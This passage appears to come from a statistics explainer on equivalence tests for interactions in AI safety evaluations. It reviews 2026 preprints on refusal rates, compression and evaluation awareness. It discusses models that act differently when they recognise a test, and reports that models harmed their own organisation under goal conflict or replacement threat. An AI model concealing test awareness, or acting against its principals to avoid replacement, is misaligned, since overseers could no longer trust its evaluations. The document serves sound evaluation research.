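| Goal conflict only | 18% | 6% | 7.3% |
| Replacement threat only | 18% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Both conditions | 31% | 10% | 14.4% |

In the other runs, D is +3.2 points instead of +1. If the model recognized the test in half of the runs with both conditions, D in the other runs would be +8.8 points.

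In the reasoning of three Claude 4.5 models, Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflicts and threats each raised the odds of a statement of suspicion by at most about this factor of 2, which was less than they had expected. But this regression had no interaction terms either, so it does not test whether a goal conflict and a threat together raise suspicion more than their separate effects would predict.

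Researchers dispute how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other experiments with conflicting results. In one from 2025, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another from 2026, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

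The direction in which recognition shifts D can also vary. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates two kinds of suspicion in the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it took the request as a test of its boundaries. If a combined condition made the first interpretation more likely, recognition could inflate D instead of hiding it.

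An evaluator should therefore measure recognition in each cell. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) does something similar for preference cues that reach a model from the user or through a tool. A judge flagged reasoning about being tested in 2.7% of runs with user cues and 0.9% of runs with tool cues. Excluding the flagged runs slightly increased the difference being studied in some models, for example from 0.215 to 0.241 in Kimi K2.6. This suggests that stated recognition did not create the difference. But according to the paper, judge errors and selection could still affect the comparison, since the remaining runs may differ in other ways.

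Removing flagged runs also leaves in any run where the model recognizes the test but doesn't say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from real conversations. In all six open-weight models, the best probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one over 70% of the time. Yet a judge found no sign of suspicion in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts. A prompt's probe score also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

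A probe score does not prove that recognition affected what the model did, and the probes may partly have responded to differences in style between benchmarks and real conversations. But the results mean that an evaluator cannot take a low rate of stated suspicion as proof that the model was unaware. With access to the model's internals, she can compare probe scores across the four cells. She can also repeat the experiment while steering the model (altering its internal activity) toward treating the scenario as real, and see whether D changes. However, strong steering made some models in the study give empty or degenerate answers.

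Making the scenarios more believable may help more. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that whether models recognize an evaluation depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the setting looks. Removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own reasoning eliminated this recognition, even in capable models. The evaluator could look for a plausible reason for a goal conflict and a replacement to occur together, such as a change of management that causes both.

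If recognition remains much more common in the cell with both conditions, the interaction should count as undecided even if it passes TOST. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who similarly declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

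## How have AI studies supported claims of no difference or interaction?

AI researchers have begun to use equivalence tests, mostly to claim that a change to a model leaves its behavior the same. Such a claim compares two rates, while an interaction involves four. Researchers who run factorial experiments usually test only whether interactions are significant. Most of this work is in 2026 preprints.

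### A faster way to generate text

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, makes them less safe. In this method, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens (words or parts of words) and the larger target model checks them. The worry is that a draft model that complies with harmful requests could influence the final answer.

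In Kadadekar's preprint, three pairs of models answered 953 prompts with and without speculative decoding, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed TOST at ±3 percentage points. In the other two, both versions scored 100%, so the Wald standard error was zero and the test did not work. Kadadekar flags these two separately instead of counting them as failures. Price and Bonett's adjustment would have solved the problem. For 200 questions, it gives a 90% interval of −1.1 to +1.1 points, which is within the ±3-point margin.

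The other results are harder to reconcile with the margin. Kadadekar puts the smallest detectable difference for each pair of models at 7.4 to 8.3 points. This usually means the difference that an ordinary test would find 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error would then be at least 2.6 points, and the 90% interval would extend at least 4.3 points on either side of the estimate, so TOST at ±3 could not pass even if the two rates were identical.

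Both figures could be right if the detectable difference treats the two sets of answers as independent and TOST compares them prompt by prompt. But the program Kadadekar describes for running the test takes only each version's totals, so it cannot pair the answers. In the paper's sample report, both versions refuse 79% of 100 harmful requests and pass the test. With only totals, two versions with that refusal rate would need about 1,000 requests each to pass.

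Pairing cannot explain every pass either. One comparison between two number formats passes with a difference of +2.7 points on 120 prompts. To pass, the upper end of its 90% interval would have to be less than 0.3 points above the estimate. Even if every changed answer had changed in the same direction, an interval that narrow would require about 7,900 prompts.

The conclusion about speculative decoding probably holds, because there is better evidence for it than the equivalence tests. With the stricter way of checking tokens, only 10 of 2,859 answers changed safety category. If all ten had changed in the same direction, the difference across the 1,404 answers to safety prompts would be 0.7 percentage points, and the upper limit of the paired 90% interval would be about 1.1.

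The algorithm should also produce this result. At temperature zero, the target model should accept only tokens it would have chosen itself, so the draft model cannot change the answer apart from rounding errors. Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, and all 4,006 outputs stayed identical. Researchers have no comparable guarantee that a goal conflict and a replacement threat act separately, so they must rely much more on statistics.

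Kadadekar also required a small effect size, measured by Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Cohen's h gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. The cut-off of 0.1 was chosen after the data were collected, when the largest value for refusals was 0.024. Kadadekar calls this "a real methodological weakness" and advises later users to adopt 0.2 until independent data exist. But a higher cut-off makes equivalence easier to claim. With a cut-off of 0.2, misbehavior rates of 2% and 5.7% could count as equivalent.

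### A repair for lost refusals

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Operators can speed it up by using fewer experts per token. *SafeStart*, a preprint by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), found that this can weaken refusals. When a prompt told one model not to refuse, using fewer experts raised the share of harmful requests it answered by 18.4 percentage points. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 2 percentage points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

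Their remedy, SafeStart, uses all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. They count a change as equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lies within ±3 points. This margin is achievable because every version of a model answered the same 472 requests, which allows a paired comparison. The original model answered 46.6% of the requests, so an unpaired interval would extend about 5.3 points to either side, too wide to fit within the margin. If 5% of the answers change between versions, a paired interval extends only about 1.7 points to either side.

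Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also reran the unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, because processing requests in batches is not exactly reproducible. Across 84 comparisons, the net change was as large as 2.75 points, so any single difference below 3 points warrants caution. A lasting rise of 3 points could still be harmful.

They then tested 889 new requests, using an analysis they had fixed before generating any answers. In three models, using fewer experts raised harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 points without SafeStart and by 0.6 to 2.6 points with it. The abstract reports that SafeStart passed a non-inferiority test in only two of the three models. The experiment also includes a positive control, since the same requests produced large increases without SafeStart.

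### An audit of claims that nothing changed

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, then claim that it performs as well as the original. Singh (2026), in the preprint *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims from research papers, descriptions of published models and vendors' documentation. None had a numerical margin declared in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the tasks behind it. Five came with too little information for any numerical assessment. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and the sample is too small to represent the whole field.

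Two models can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Singh calls the share of questions on which one is right and the other wrong "churn". In 1,707 comparisons based on published results, typical churn was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. The models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

An average over several criteria can also hide differences. The preprint *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) compared AI-written mathematics questions with official ones from the SAT, a US college admission test. Both AI judges gave the AI-written questions slightly higher average ratings, but only 9 to 12 of the 24 quality criteria passed an equivalence test, depending on the judge and the analysis.

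Churn determines how many questions an equivalence test needs. In one of Singh's examples, two ways of compressing a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, with a churn of 17.66%. Singh calculates the number needed for a margin of ±2 points as

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.1766/0.02² ≈ 2,730

and gives the power as 80%. But this is the formula for a one-sided test. For TOST, 2,730 problems give only 60% power when the true difference is zero, and 80% takes about 3,780. The figures in Singh's tables need the same increase of 39%.

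This does not affect Singh's reporting standard, which has five lines:

- Declare a margin.
- Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
- Report churn beside the net difference.
- Compare the sample size with the number required.
- Release the results for every question.

Singh applies the standard to the example with 1,000 problems but leaves the second line incomplete. The report gives a 95% interval of −2.24 to +1.34 points and notes that there is no TOST verdict.

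### Where the margins come from

Two studies outside safety also used equivalence tests. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a peer-reviewed conference paper, tested whether encouraging models to reason for longer helps them solve puzzles. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, asked 47 people to rate the answers of ten models. Eight models had similar scores, and the researchers tested all 28 pairs of them for equivalence.

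| Study | Margin | Reason or nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | ±3 points | No reason given |
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | ±3 points | Slightly above the largest change between reruns |
| Singh | ±2 points | One planning threshold for all the audited claims |
| Guo and colleagues | ±5 points | Close to a known effect of 5.7 points |
| Aledhari and colleagues | ±5 points, then ±3 | Described as the smallest effect of interest |

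Guo and colleagues also use a 5-point threshold for a different comparison in their study, and there they explain the figure. Telling models the correct number of steps raised their accuracy by 5.7 points on average. If models failed only because they preferred the wrong length, training them on solutions of the right length should help about as much. The researchers therefore expected training to raise accuracy by at least 5 points, but it rose by 0.9 points.

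A threshold based on a known effect is easier to defend than a round number, but an average effect can mislead. The researchers trained only Llama-3.1-8B, and telling that model the correct number of steps had raised its accuracy by 3.7 points, so the threshold of 5 exceeded the known effect in the model they tested. Their conclusion still holds because 0.9 is well below 3.7, but a gain of 4 points would have counted as a failure even though it matched the known effect.

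Narrower margins require more questions, which also encourages researchers to choose wide ones. Singh's figures for MMLU with typical churn are 962 questions for a margin of ±3 points, 2,164 for ±2 and 8,656 for ±1, so 1,000 questions are enough only for the widest of the three. Reporting results at a second, narrower margin helps readers with stricter requirements. In the study by Aledhari and colleagues, for example, all 28 pairs passed at ±5 points and 24 passed at ±3.

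None of the reasons in the table concerns harm, although a 3-point margin would allow one of Kadadekar's models to go from answering 2% of harmful requests to answering 5%.

### Studies of interactions

In the preprint *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found large interactions in a 2×2 experiment on six models. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which a model could take a proposed action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differed by one fact, which made the action safe in one and unsafe in the other. The experiment varied whether the prompt presented the choice as a checkpoint or as a natural continuation of the task, and whether the model could choose alternative actions or could only take the proposed action or stop.

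The outcome is not a misbehavior rate. It is the model's sensitivity to the safety fact:

sensitivity = P(takes the action when safe) − P(takes the action when unsafe)

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, allowing alternatives lowered sensitivity from 41.1 to 32.8 points at a checkpoint, and from 42.1 to 9.7 points in a natural continuation. The interaction is the difference between these two drops, (41.1 − 32.8) − (42.1 − 9.7) = −24.1 points. In the other five models, the interaction ranged from +12.1 to +28.0 points.

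Each sensitivity contains two rates, so this interaction is a contrast of eight rates instead of the four in D. It cannot show whether the two conditions together produce more unsafe actions than their separate effects predict, because sensitivity also falls when a model takes fewer safe actions.

The results still give reason not to assume, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, that interactions are probably smaller than the effects of single factors. In Mistral Small 3.2, the interaction was 28.0 points, while the average effects of the two conditions were 10.9 and −4.3. The average interaction over all six models is +10.7, even though DeepSeek's is strongly negative. Chen and colleagues avoid masking such differences by reporting each model separately.

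In the preprint *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring D. They divided each of 190 harmful requests into an instruction ("write a script") and a harmful operation, then wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish. In their main analysis of two models, they ran eight tests of whether the two translations interact in their effect on refusals. One interaction was significant after correction for 46 tests: +4.7 points (95% interval 2.1 to 7.9) in a DeepSeek model when both parts were in Spanish.

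The other seven results do not show that those interactions are absent, especially since correcting for many tests makes real interactions harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that they are absent. When one contrast in another part of their study was estimated at zero, they noted that its interval included differences of about 5 points in either direction and did not establish equivalence.

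The significant interaction has a 90% interval of roughly 2.3 to 7.1 points, so with a margin of ±5 points the data show that the interaction exists but not whether it is large enough to matter. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the two models added later, refused at least 97.4% of requests in every combination of languages, which left little room for an interaction.

The two conditions in the invented experiment resemble those in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models would harm their own organization. According to an excerpt in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested showed some willingness to do so when they faced obstacles to their goals. This finding shows that the behavior can occur, but calculating D requires the counts for all four cells.

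None of these studies reports an equivalence test for an interaction in its main results. Researchers could run one on the data from the multilingual study, because Zhou and colleagues provide the labels for each request. The researchers would have to choose the equivalence margin without relying on the published estimates.

### What a report should state

Singh's five lines need some additions before they can support a claim about an interaction. A report should state:

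- **The claim.** Whether "no interaction" refers to differences or ratios, whether it excludes only harmful excess, and which models and scenarios it covers.
- **The margin.** Its size, the reason for it, and when the researchers fixed it.
- **The counts.** Runs and cases of misbehavior in all four cells, for each model and scenario, with results for each prompt if the cells share prompts.
- **The result.** D with its 90% interval, and how the researchers calculated that interval, including what they did about shared prompts and cells at 0% or 100%.
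- **The sample size.** The power of the equivalence test, with the rates and the true D that the calculation assumes.
- **The checks.** How often the model noticed each condition, whether a positive control worked, how accurate the judge was in each cell, and how often the model recognized the test.
- **The verdict.** Interaction shown, interaction negligible or undecided, with the smallest margin that the data would have met.

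For interactions, the counterpart of churn is the number of prompts whose interaction contrast, d, is not zero. In the paired version of the invented experiment, 45 of the 500 prompts departed from additivity, which a report of only the average (+1 point) would not show.

For the original version, with 2,000 independent runs and a 12% limit on the combined rate, a short report of the main result could read: "The additive prediction is 9%, so the limit allows an interaction of at most +3 points. We estimated +1.0 points (90% interval −2.4 to +4.4), so we have not shown that the interaction is below 3 points. The smallest upper margin we could have met with these data is 4.4 points. If the true interaction is zero, a test with 80% power needs about 1,411 runs per cell, and we had 500."
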